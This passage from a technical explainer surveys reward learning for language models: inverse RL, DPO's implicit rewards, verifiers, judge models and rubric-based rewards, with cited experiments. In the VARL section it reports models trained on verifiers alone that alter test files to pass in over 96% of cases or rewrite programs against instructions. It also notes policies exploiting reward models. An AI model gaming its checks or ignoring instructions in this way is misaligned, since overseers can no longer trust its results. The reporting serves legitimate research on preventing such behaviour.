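This also limits the claim that SFT leaves a reward unused. Li and colleagues start from the same likelihood as SFT but require the policy to be the best one for some reward under a KL penalty. If the reward can take any value, that requirement excludes almost nothing, and both methods have the same ideal solution. Their example has three possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, and only one demonstration. SFT moves all the probability to the demonstrated answer. If the reward must lie between 0 and $R$, IRL gives that answer a probability of $e^{R/\beta}/(2 + e^{R/\beta})$, which is 79% when $R/\beta = 2$, and leaves about 11% for each of the others. Without the cap, the reward would grow without limit and IRL would reach the same solution as SFT. So the benefit of IRL has to come from limits on the reward, from a different divergence,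 or from what the model's own samples add when data is scarce.

### Do mistakes compound in text?

SFT trains the model to continue text that an expert wrote, but in use the model continues text that it wrote itself. If it opens with "The sunset is deep red", it has to continue from an opening that no demonstration prepared it for. Researchers usually trace this concern to a 2011 imitation learning paper by Ross and colleagues, which proposed asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches.

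Let $\epsilon$ be the chance of a mistake at each token while the text so far is still good, and $T$ the number of tokens. If a mistake spoils only its own token, the expected number of bad tokens is $T\epsilon$. If it spoils everything after it too, the number grows roughly with the square of the length, and the standard worst-case bound is $T^2\epsilon$. With one mistake per thousand tokens, the results are:

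| Length | Recovers at once: $T\epsilon$ | Never recovers: expected bad tokens | Worst-case bound: $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

IRL should help because the model trains on its own answers, including the mistakes, and can learn to recover. But Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that exact recovery is impossible in a single-turn answer, because a language model can only append text and the mistaken token remains. They found larger gains from IRL on datasets with longer answers, as the theory predicts. Yet adding the model's own samples to training barely improved its accuracy on school mathematics problems, although its answers became more varied. If compounding mistakes were the main weakness of SFT, those samples should have helped accuracy most.

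How close errors come to the squared bound probably depends on the task. A long solution to a mathematics problem can include a wrong attempt and still reach the right result, but a one-sentence summary that begins with an invented fact stays wrong. Long stories seem to be the worst case. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) found that SFT made a model's stories lose coherence and fall into repetitive loops, and lowered their win rate against human stories. The paper attributes this to compounding errors but didn't test that explanation separately.

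### Extracting rewards from fine-tuning data

Wulfmeier and colleagues avoided adversarial training with a method called IQLearn, which they rewrote as SFT plus one extra term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\left(v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\, v(s')\right)^2\right]$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ the next token, $s'$ the text with that token added, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The value function $v$ estimates how much reward is still to come, and the extra term ties each token's probability to the change in that estimate. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary SFT. The basic version needs no samples from the model, which saves time. On the largest T5 model tested, a training step took 1.36 seconds, compared with 1.03 for SFT, and generating samples would add 1.82 seconds.

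IQLearn brought small gains in task performance and larger ones in the variety of answers. GAIL was much harder to use. It worked on the T5 models only after SFT had brought them close to the data, and the team had great difficulty stabilizing it on PaLM 2.

They also compared the extracted rewards with other measures of quality. For summaries of Reddit posts, the rank correlation between the reward and a standard measure of word overlap with the human summary was 0.64, compared with -0.05 for a reward derived from SFT. For mathematics, the correlation with correctness was only 0.17. So the reward tracked resemblance to the demonstrations much better than correctness, and it needed some samples from the model to track even resemblance consistently.

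Li and colleagues tested two IRL methods, one with a separate reward model and an implicit one that uses only the language model's own probabilities. In one test, they trained on only the winning answers from a dataset of comparisons. SFT gave the unseen losing answers higher probability than the winning ones, while both IRL methods ranked the winning answers higher.

Their other results are less persuasive. For the version with a separate reward model, they used an existing reward model to select the 10,000 best demonstrations and graded the results with that same model, so the demonstrations already contained preference information. The implicit version raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03, but SPIN, a self-play method that Li and colleagues show to be a special case of theirs, reached 61.02.

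### Choosing what to contrast

Sun and van der Schaar identified a problem with training a discriminator to distinguish demonstrations from a model's answers. Their demonstrations came from GPT-4 and their answers from much smaller models, so a discriminator could tell the two apart by favorite verbs or formatting without learning anything about quality. Using the fine-tuned model's answers would be even worse, because they are closer in quality to the demonstrations and the irrelevant differences count for more.

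So they left the demonstrations out of the discriminator's training data. They used the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and trained the discriminator to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the initial model's. Because one model was trained from the other, their answers are similar in most ways, and the differences should come mainly from the demonstrations. The discriminator learns how SFT changed the model's answers, and best-of-N selection moves them further in the same direction. This only works if SFT improved the model.

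They tested it on harmlessness and helpfulness prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Best-of-N with this reward beat the fine-tuned model 68% of the time on harmlessness and lost 18%. On helpfulness, it won 93% and lost 3%. Against best-of-N with a reward model trained on comparisons, it won 42% and lost 23% on harmlessness, but won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness. It's a good result that this reward roughly matched one trained on comparisons without using any. However, GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, which may favor a reward learned from GPT-4's style.

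*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes DR-IRL, a method that uses a separate reward model and set of demonstrations for each category of harmful request. Training also accounts for how hard the examples are, and an outer loop periodically updates the reference policy.

### Demonstrations without a verifier, or alongside one

Cai and colleagues made the discriminator much more capable. In their method, RARO, one language model acts as both the policy and the discriminator, or critic. As the policy, it reasons and writes an answer. As the critic, it sees that answer and the expert's without being told which is which, reasons about them, and either picks the expert's or declares a tie. RL rewards the critic for being right and the policy when its answer is mistaken for the expert's. Comparing pairs solves a problem with judging single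 answers, where the critic can only guess once the policy is nearly perfect, so its verdicts become noise.

| Task and model size | SFT | RARO | RL with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach 24 from four numbers), 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath (general mathematics), 7B | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, win rate against expert poems, 7B | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

On Countdown, the policy learned to try combinations, check them and backtrack, although the demonstrations contained answers without reasoning. This is the best evidence that demonstrations contain information SFT doesn't extract. The mathematics results may overstate how well the method works, however, because the expert's answer partly serves as a verifier. The critic can call a tie when the policy's answer matches the expert's, and work out which is right when it doesn't. Poetry has no such shortcut,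 but GPT-5 was the only judge of the poems. Removing the critic's reasoning lowered accuracy on DeepMath with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as SFT.

Damani and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence in VARL, which multiplies a verifier's verdict (1 or 0) by the discriminator's probability that a human wrote the answer. An answer that fails the check therefore gets no reward, however human it looks. In an experiment on fixing bugs, training on unit tests alone led a model to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, similar to training on unit tests alone, with edits about as small as those of human programmers.

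In a second task, the model could pass the verifier by altering the test file. Training on the verifier alone led the model to cheat in over 96% of cases, even with a KL penalty toward the SFT model. VARL cut this to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, although a tenth of the demonstrations contained the same cheat. Once cheating becomes more common in the model's answers than in the demonstrations, the discriminator treats it as evidence that the model wrote the answer and lowers the reward. The same mechanism preserved variety in a story-writing task. More than half of the stories from a model trained only on a judge's scores had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, while VARL stayed much closer to the human mix. Adversarial imitation therefore need not narrow a model's output. The account of reverse KL suggests that it does, but VARL's reward corresponds to a different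 divergence.

But when Damani and colleagues removed the verifier and kept only the discriminator, bug-fixing accuracy didn't improve. The demonstrations directly show that the edits are small, but judging whether a fix is correct takes reasoning. RARO's critic could do some of that reasoning, which is probably why RARO worked without a verifier.

### A reward with eight features

Wiliński and colleagues instead made the discriminator as simple as they could. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from a judge model, the share of the text that belongs to each of five automatically extracted topics, and the length. A logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products has 44 weights, few enough to inspect individually. The reward is $\log D$, not the log-odds. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote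 the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and each audience has its own discriminator. The reward doesn't come from demonstrations alone, because a judge model supplies two of the features.

The discriminators separated GPT-5.1's answers from those of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, quite well. Their held-out AUC, the chance that a random GPT-5.1 answer scores above a random GPT-OSS-20B answer, was 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. Wiliński and colleagues then had GPT-OSS-20B write 16 answers to each prompt and compared the top-scoring one with another picked at random. The top-scoring answer won only 58% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

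Telling expert answers from model answers is easier than ranking the model's answers because any consistent difference between expert and model is enough. Suppose the expert ends every answer with a follow-up question and the model never does. A discriminator that uses only the last sentence would have an AUC of 1, yet it would give all 16 of the model's answers the same score, so the choice of the best one would be random. Ranking has to rely on differences among the model's answers to the same prompt. Wiliński and colleagues found little such variation in their samples, which they consider a plausible reason for the modest result. Ordinary comparisons avoid the problem because the winning and losing answers usually come from the same model.

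A discriminator that learns more than surface differences can rank answers. Cai and colleagues used RARO's critic to run a knockout tournament among 16 of the policy's own answers, which raised the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41% to 54%.

PARED did better as a reward for training. The table gives win rates against the original Qwen2.5-3B model, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Judge scores only" means training on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without a discriminator. DPO, which trains directly on pairs of answers, used the expert's answers as winners and the model's as losers.

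| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 79.0% | – |
| Judge scores only | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED added almost seven points to SFT, so the demonstrations were still useful after the model had trained on them. The lead over DPO is less certain, since the confidence intervals overlap. On a second model, Gemma 3 4B, PARED after SFT reached 61.8%, against 50.1% for SFT alone. Training on a plain average of the judge scores reached 75.9%, so the learned weights did worse there. It's also unclear whether imitation explains the gains, because in the runs that began after SFT, the model's features moved further from the expert's during training.

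The readable weights made it possible to diagnose a training failure. Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminators once, froze them, and trained the SFT model against them. Average length rose from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The weights on length and on its square were both positive, so longer answers always scored higher on those terms. For adults, ignoring interactions with other features, this increase in length adds about 2.4 to the log-odds of being rated an expert answer, which multiplies the odds by more than ten. By the end the AUC had fallen to 0.08, meaning that the discriminators nearly always rated the model's answers as more expert than the expert's own. The trained model's win rate against the original was only 58.1%.

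Refitting the discriminators on the model's recent answers during training kept the average answer length near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% in the table. Removing length from the features worked almost as well. Without length, the version with frozen discriminators reached 83.7% after SFT, and the refitted version reached 84.6%. For a model that skipped SFT, removing length helped far more than refitting did, raising PARED's win rate from 72.1% to 84.6%.

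## Reading the score out of the language model itself

Most of the methods so far train a separate model to produce the score, then use it to improve the language model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the language model can be trained directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Their method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). Anyone with the trained model and the reference policy can then score any answer using the probabilities the two models assign to it. Researchers call this score an implicit reward, and they call the output of a separate reward model an explicit reward.

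### Solving for the reward

DPO takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty (reference probability times exp(reward / $\beta$), divided by $Z(x)$) and uses it in reverse. Taking the logarithm of both sides and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term contains the sum over all possible answers that nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the log-ratio, the logarithm of an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. For the Mars prompt, with $\beta = 1$ and $\log Z(x) = 1.08$:

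| Answer | Reference probability | Best policy's probability | Log-ratio | Log-ratio + 1.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short, correct) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 2 |
| B (padded, correct) | 0.50 | 0.46 | -0.08 | 1 |
| C (confident, wrong) | 0.30 | 0.04 | -2.08 | -1 |

The last column contains the original rewards, but you can compare A and B without it because their log-ratios differ by 1, just as their rewards do.

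In practice the best policy is unknown, so DPO starts from the reference policy and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The loss is the one for reward models, with $\beta$ times the log-ratio in place of the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

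Each comparison pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, again in proportion to one minus the predicted chance of that choice. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

Two rewards that differ only by a term for the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every such family of rewards includes a log-ratio, so restricting the reward to log-ratios doesn't change which choices or best policies it can represent. Conversely, a lemma in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that a policy is the best one for its own implicit reward, as long as it never writes anything the reference policy couldn't. This applies to bad policies too. A model trained to say that Martian sunsets are red has an implicit reward that ranks answer C first, and the model is optimal under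 that reward. Every language model has an implicit reward, so having one is no evidence that the reward is good. With DPO, its quality has to come from the comparisons, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly describes the log-ratio as a reward model in its own right.

### How well DPO trains a policy

DPO needs no sampling during training and no RL algorithm. To compare it with PPO, Rafailov and colleagues first used a task with a known reward, in which GPT-2-large had to write movie reviews that a classifier would rate as positive. DPO got more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own ratings. Both methods have the same objective, so the result reflects how well each one optimizes it.

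On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the win rates against human summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. The trained models had at most 6 billion parameters. These experiments evaluated the trained policy's own answers, so they don't show how well its log-ratio ranks answers from other models.

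### Using the log-ratio to rank answers

To score an answer, a developer runs it through both the trained model and the reference model and adds up the differences in log-probability over its tokens. This implicit reward can rank candidate answers, as best-of-N requires, although Sun and van der Schaar argued that only reward models make it possible to improve answers after training. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points to an earlier system, V-STaR, in which one model proposes several solutions and a DPO-trained model ranks them.

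The scores are comparable only within one prompt, because $\log Z(x)$ differs between prompts. Suppose every answer to another prompt has a reward of 2. The best policy for that prompt is the reference policy, so all the log-ratios are zero. Answer A also has a reward of 2, but its log-ratio is 0.92.

A score below zero isn't a bad sign either. The log-ratio averaged over the reference policy's own answers equals minus a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the two policies differ. For the Mars prompt, the average is -0.48. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers before running DPO. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out that the average implicit reward of those answers should then fall during DPO training. DPO lowers the probability of the preferred answers, lowers that of the rejected ones even more, and shifts the lost probability to answers that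 nobody compared.

Some methods don't use a reference policy. SimPO uses the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as its reward. For a policy trained with DPO, leaving out the reference would lose most of the signal. The trained policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.50 and 0.46, so their log-probabilities differ by only 0.08. The gap of 1 appears only after dividing by the reference probabilities, which corrects for how likely each answer was before training.

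### A score for every token

An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues worked out what each term in the sum means. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a partial text $s$, meaning the reward that the best policy can still expect from there, net of the KL penalty. If the token $a$ turns $s$ into $s'$, then

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

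A token's score is its immediate reward plus the change in the value of the text. Suppose A and B both open with "Blue", C opens with "Deep", and the whole reward arrives at the end. The value is 1.08 before the first token, 1.40 after "Blue", and -1 after "Deep", because only the wrong answer can follow "Deep". So "Blue" scores 0.32 and "Deep" scores -2.08. The rest of A adds 0.60 and the rest of B subtracts 0.40, giving the totals in the table. In principle, a comparison of finished answers can therefore show which word went wrong.

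There is little evidence that this happens in practice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The token scores changed at both edits and stayed about the same elsewhere. The researchers call this result qualitative and recommend larger studies. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked token scores over a training run and found limited overlap between the 20% of tokens with the largest scores at earlier checkpoints and those at the final checkpoint, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting any single token's score.

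The equation also implies that the answer with the most reward, net of the penalty, is the most probable answer under the trained policy. Beam search is an approximate way to find this answer by extending several promising partial answers at once. With five beams, it raised the win rate of DPO-trained summarizers by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues interpret as over-optimization.

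### Does ordinary training already produce a reward?

DPO still needs comparisons. *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (Hao, Liu and Mou, 2022) makes the stronger claim that a reward is available without them, because ordinary next-token training (teacher forcing) is already a form of IRL.

They assume that the author of a text picks each token with probability proportional to $\exp(q)$, where $q$ is the total reward from picking that token and then continuing as well as possible. This is the noisily rational chooser again, choosing one token at a time. A language model turns its logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token, into probabilities by exactly the same formula. In text, a token always leads to the same next state, so there is nothing else to estimate. Finding the $q$ that makes the training texts most probable is therefore the same calculation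 as next-token training, and the logits $f$ can serve as $q$. The reward for a token is its own logit minus the best logit available at the next step:

$$r(s,a) = f(s,a) - \max_{a'} f(s',a')$$

When these rewards are added up over an answer, each token after the first contributes its logit minus the highest logit at that position. This difference is zero if the token was the model's top choice and negative otherwise, so the highest-scoring answer is the one the model would write by always picking its most probable next token.

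Hao and colleagues fine-tuned a T5 model on 60,000 dialogue pairs, then used this reward to train it with RL on a million lines of film dialogue, which served as prompts without example replies. BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap with human replies, rose from 3.69 to 4.30. Self-training on the same extra prompts, in which the model learns from its own outputs, reached only 3.73, so the additional prompts alone don't explain the gain. The same method raised the main paraphrasing score from 23.27 to 23.78. Both gains are modest, and both measures reward similarity to a reference text.

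Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make the same case for large language models. They derive what they call an endogenous reward from any model trained on next-token prediction. They prove that this reward is equivalent to one learned by offline IRL (IRL from a fixed set of demonstrations), and that RL on it gives a policy with a better error bound than the original model's. In their experiments, the endogenous reward outperformed existing judge-model methods and could surpass explicitly trained reward models. They conclude that developers could elicit what the model has already learned instead of training a reward model.

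The endogenous reward for a whole answer is the answer's log-probability plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Before any preference training, the Mars model's log-probabilities are -0.69 for B, -1.20 for C and -1.61 for A, so the reward would rank the padded answer first, the false one second and the short, correct one last. IRL treats the training text as the work of an expert, so a common mistake in the text counts as something the expert wanted. Rafailov and colleagues made this point in the DPO paper, with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should be able to recognize the misconception, but nobody wants the model to repeat it half the time. Length also affects the reward. At an average probability of 0.8 per token, a 100-token answer has a log-probability of about -22 and a 200-token answer about -45, regardless of content.

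Training on the endogenous reward mostly shifts probability toward outputs the model was already likely to write. With a KL penalty and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy is proportional to the square of the original probabilities, which moves A, B and C from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to about 0.11, 0.66 and 0.24. This helps when the most probable answer is also the best one, as may often be the case for a well-trained model, but it hurts here because B is not the best answer.

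Another reason to doubt the strong claim is that ordinary next-token training may yield a less reliable score than IRL, even if the two are equivalent in theory. The IRL method of Wulfmeier and colleagues adds a term that ordinary training lacks, and their analysis of the extracted rewards suggests that IRL can make reward functions more robust.

### Why implicit rewards generalize worse

Even with comparisons, implicit rewards rank new answers less accurately than explicit reward models do, especially when the data differs from the training set, as Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. This is strange, because the two can share the same language model, data and loss. They differ only in the last step, where the explicit model applies a linear layer to the language model's internal state and the implicit one uses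 the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them. This rules out the explanation that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn both, since raising an answer's reward means raising its probability. If the correct answers together have a probability of one in a billion, a reward gap of 1 (with $\beta = 1$) requires raising that to at most 2.7 in a billion, and the model still almost never writes one. They confirmed this on a task of recognizing routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model recognized 99.3% of unseen cases, slightly more than the explicit one's 98.0%, but generated no correct routes.

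Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact words. Suppose that raters prefer "Blue" to "Red" as a one-word answer to the Mars question, and that training raises the logit of "Blue" by 1 and lowers that of "Red" by 1. If the model's internal states stay fixed, no other logit changes:

| Answer | Reference probability | After training | Implicit reward ($\beta = 1$) |
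|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (preferred) | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Red (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.10 | -1.36 |
| Azure (unseen) | 0.10 | 0.07 | -0.36 |
| Crimson (unseen) | 0.10 | 0.07 | -0.36 |

"Azure" loses probability because "Blue" gained it, and ends up level with "Crimson". An explicit reward model scores the internal state, which is probably similar for "Azure" and "Blue", so what it learns about one carries over to the other. Razin and colleagues prove a general result for one-token answers and fixed internal states. On unseen tokens, the implicit reward model is never more accurate than chance, while the explicit one can succeed if the internal states separate good answers from bad.

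Implicit reward models can do worse than chance at ranking longer answers. In one experiment, explicit and implicit reward models were trained to prefer four phrases agreeing with a statement over four phrases disagreeing with it. Both kinds ranked the original phrases perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time, but the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time.

That test used very few phrases. Razin and colleagues also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on two ordinary datasets, one of general chat and one of mathematics. The table gives the share of pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly. "New wording" means paraphrases and translations for the chat models, and a different set of mathematics answers for the mathematics models.

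| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | New subject (mathematics, code) | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | New subject (chat, code) | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The gap reversed when the chat models had to judge mathematics and code, where the implicit ones were ten points better. Reliance on wording doesn't explain that result, and Razin and colleagues leave its cause to future work. They did rule out two other causes of the implicit models' disadvantage elsewhere. It remained when explicit models also used the internal states of earlier tokens, and when implicit models dropped the reference policy.

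More recent evidence points the same way. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B model averaged 55.4. Skywork-Reward, an explicit reward model of the same size and family, averaged 64.7, and the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model averaged 70.0. These models had different training data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the last step.

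A model that ranks answers less accurately isn't necessarily a worse policy, since DPO's summaries of news articles beat PPO's. But the explicit model looks like the safer choice for ranking other models' answers, unless the subject is far from its training data. Razin and colleagues also tested a third kind of reward model, where the score is the probability that the language model says "Yes" when asked whether an answer is good. It generalized similarly to the explicit models. The weakness therefore seems to come from scoring an answer by the probability of its own words, and a language model can still score answers well when asked to judge them.

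## Replacing the learned score with checks, rubrics and judge models

Every method so far infers the score from sources such as people's choices, example answers or a model's own probabilities. If such a score ranks the padded answer B above the short answer A, a developer can usually only guess why. Many developers prefer to start from a standard that people can read. They use a program where one can check the answer, and otherwise write out the criteria and have a language model apply them.

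### Answers a program can check

To check the answer to a mathematics problem, a program needs the correct answer and a fixed place to find the model's answer, such as a box at the end of the response. To check code, it runs the code on test cases. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

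In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), DeepSeek skipped SFT and trained a pretrained model with RL on problems in mathematics, code and logic. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between designated tags. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although the reward didn't depend on how it reasoned.

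The team said they avoided neural reward models on these tasks because they had seen policies learn to exploit such models in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. A verifier needs no retraining, since a test case stays valid however the policy's answers change. PARED's discriminators, by contrast, became unreliable unless someone refitted them to the policy's latest answers.

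A verifier also scores only what it checks. For the Mars prompt, a program that searches for the word "blue" would reject C and pass both A and B without ranking them. It would also pass an answer that says "not blue, as many people think, but deep red". In mathematics, a verifier that checks only the final result can pass an answer with invalid reasoning. And if every sampled answer to a hard problem fails, they all get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them.

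Most requests have no known result to check against. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) notes that RLVR research has mostly covered mathematical word problems, code and logic puzzles, where the reference answers are structured enough to check with simple rules. It extends RLVR by having a language model decide whether a freely worded answer agrees with the reference. Someone still has to supply that reference, and some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, don't have one.

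DeepSeek, which made the best-known case for verifiers, ran into this limit too, because training on checkable problems did little for writing or general questions. For the finished DeepSeek-R1, the team used learned rewards where it had nothing to check. It trained one reward model on 66,000 comparisons of helpfulness and another on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe. The final training stage combined these with the rule-based rewards. It raised the model's score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended questions with GPT-4 as the judge, from 75.6 to 92.3, while accuracy on AIME only rose from 78.1% to 79.8%. The ArenaHard gain may overstate the improvement, because the comparisons came from a language model that used ArenaHard's own prompt format.

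### Asking a language model for a verdict

A judge model receives the prompt, one or more answers, and instructions. It writes an assessment and ends with a verdict in a fixed format that a program can extract, such as the name of the better answer or a score from 1 to 10. For answer C, it might write that fine dust leaves the sky around the setting Sun blue, and give a score of 2. Any capable language model can do this without further training.

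Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained models specifically to judge solutions. Each training example contains a problem, a solution, the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and the right reply. The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes". This kind of score also generalized well in Razin and colleagues' tests. In the stronger version, the model first writes a step-by-step check of the solution. Because any single check can be wrong, the model writes 32 and averages the probabilities of "Yes".

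One problem involved two streaming services that cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for buying both. The solution used $10 instead of $20 as the price of the pair before the discount. An ordinary verifier, a model that outputs only a number, gave the solution a 99.9% chance of being correct. The generative verifier identified the mistake and put the chance at 0.15%.

Choosing among many solutions with the generative verifier raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 73% to 93.4%. On much harder competition problems, the same verifier raised it from 28% to 44.6%, although it had trained only on grade-school ones. Both comparisons are with a single solution, so a large part of the gain comes from having several to choose from. Results on four other tests separate the two effects:

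| Mathematics test | Single solution | Best-of-N, ordinary verifier | Best-of-N, generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The written checks add between half a point and 3.5 points, with the largest gains on the hardest material. They also take much more compute. An ordinary verifier scores 32 solutions in 32 passes, while the generative verifier writes 1,024 checks, or 32 per solution. On the competition problems, the generative verifier needed a sixth as many solutions to match the ordinary verifier's best-of-32, but five solutions still require 160 checks.

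*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to questions without a correct answer. Its 27-billion-parameter judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes its own principles for each prompt, uses them to comment on the answers, and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. The judge itself learns through RL, receiving a reward of 1 when it gives the best answer the highest score and -1 when it doesn't. Labels from preference data define the best answer.

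A developer can use more computation to judge answers by sampling several judgments and adding up the scores. Two answers might both score 8 out of 10 in one judgment, but totals from eight judgments can range from 8 to 80, so ties become rarer. A separate reward model predicts whether each judgment is correct, which guides how the scores are combined. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that sampling more judgments could improve results more than using a larger model, in comparisons with models of up to 671 billion parameters.

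Taking a majority vote over more verdicts from a judge reduces random errors but makes systematic errors more consistent. Voting helps only on questions where the judge is right more often than not. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of giving the correct verdict. A majority of nine independent verdicts is then correct about 90% of the time. If a misconception lowers the chance on one question to 30%, the majority is correct only about 10% of the time.

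Some cases don't need long reasoning. In *Reason Only When Needed*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model produce five quick responses first. If at least four agree, it returns that response. If not, it writes several chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this reached 78.4% accuracy in 2.2 seconds per problem, compared with 75.2% in 3.4 seconds when the model always reasoned at length. It also used about a third less computation, though the paper's text reports larger savings than its table supports. Replacing the scoring model with a majority vote lowered accuracy to 72.8%, because the vote often selected plausible but wrong reasoning.

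### Marking an answer against a rubric

A judge that gives one overall score still decides for itself what matters. A rubric makes that decision in advance by splitting quality into separate criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, with a reference answer as a guide. It labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge model then marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

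$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is the mark for criterion $j$ and $w_j$ its weight. A verifier is the special case with a single criterion. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. With a short rubric of this kind, and assuming that C is brief, the Mars answers get these marks:

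| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the color as blue (essential) | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Places the blue near the Sun (important) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids false claims (pitfall) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contains no padding (optional) | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The order is right, and anyone can see that B lost 0.10 for its padding. A developer who thinks this penalty is too small can change one number.

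Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This did better overall than adding up the marks, but it hides the weights inside the judge again. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, then tested the model on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark for which physicians wrote the rubrics:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
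|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

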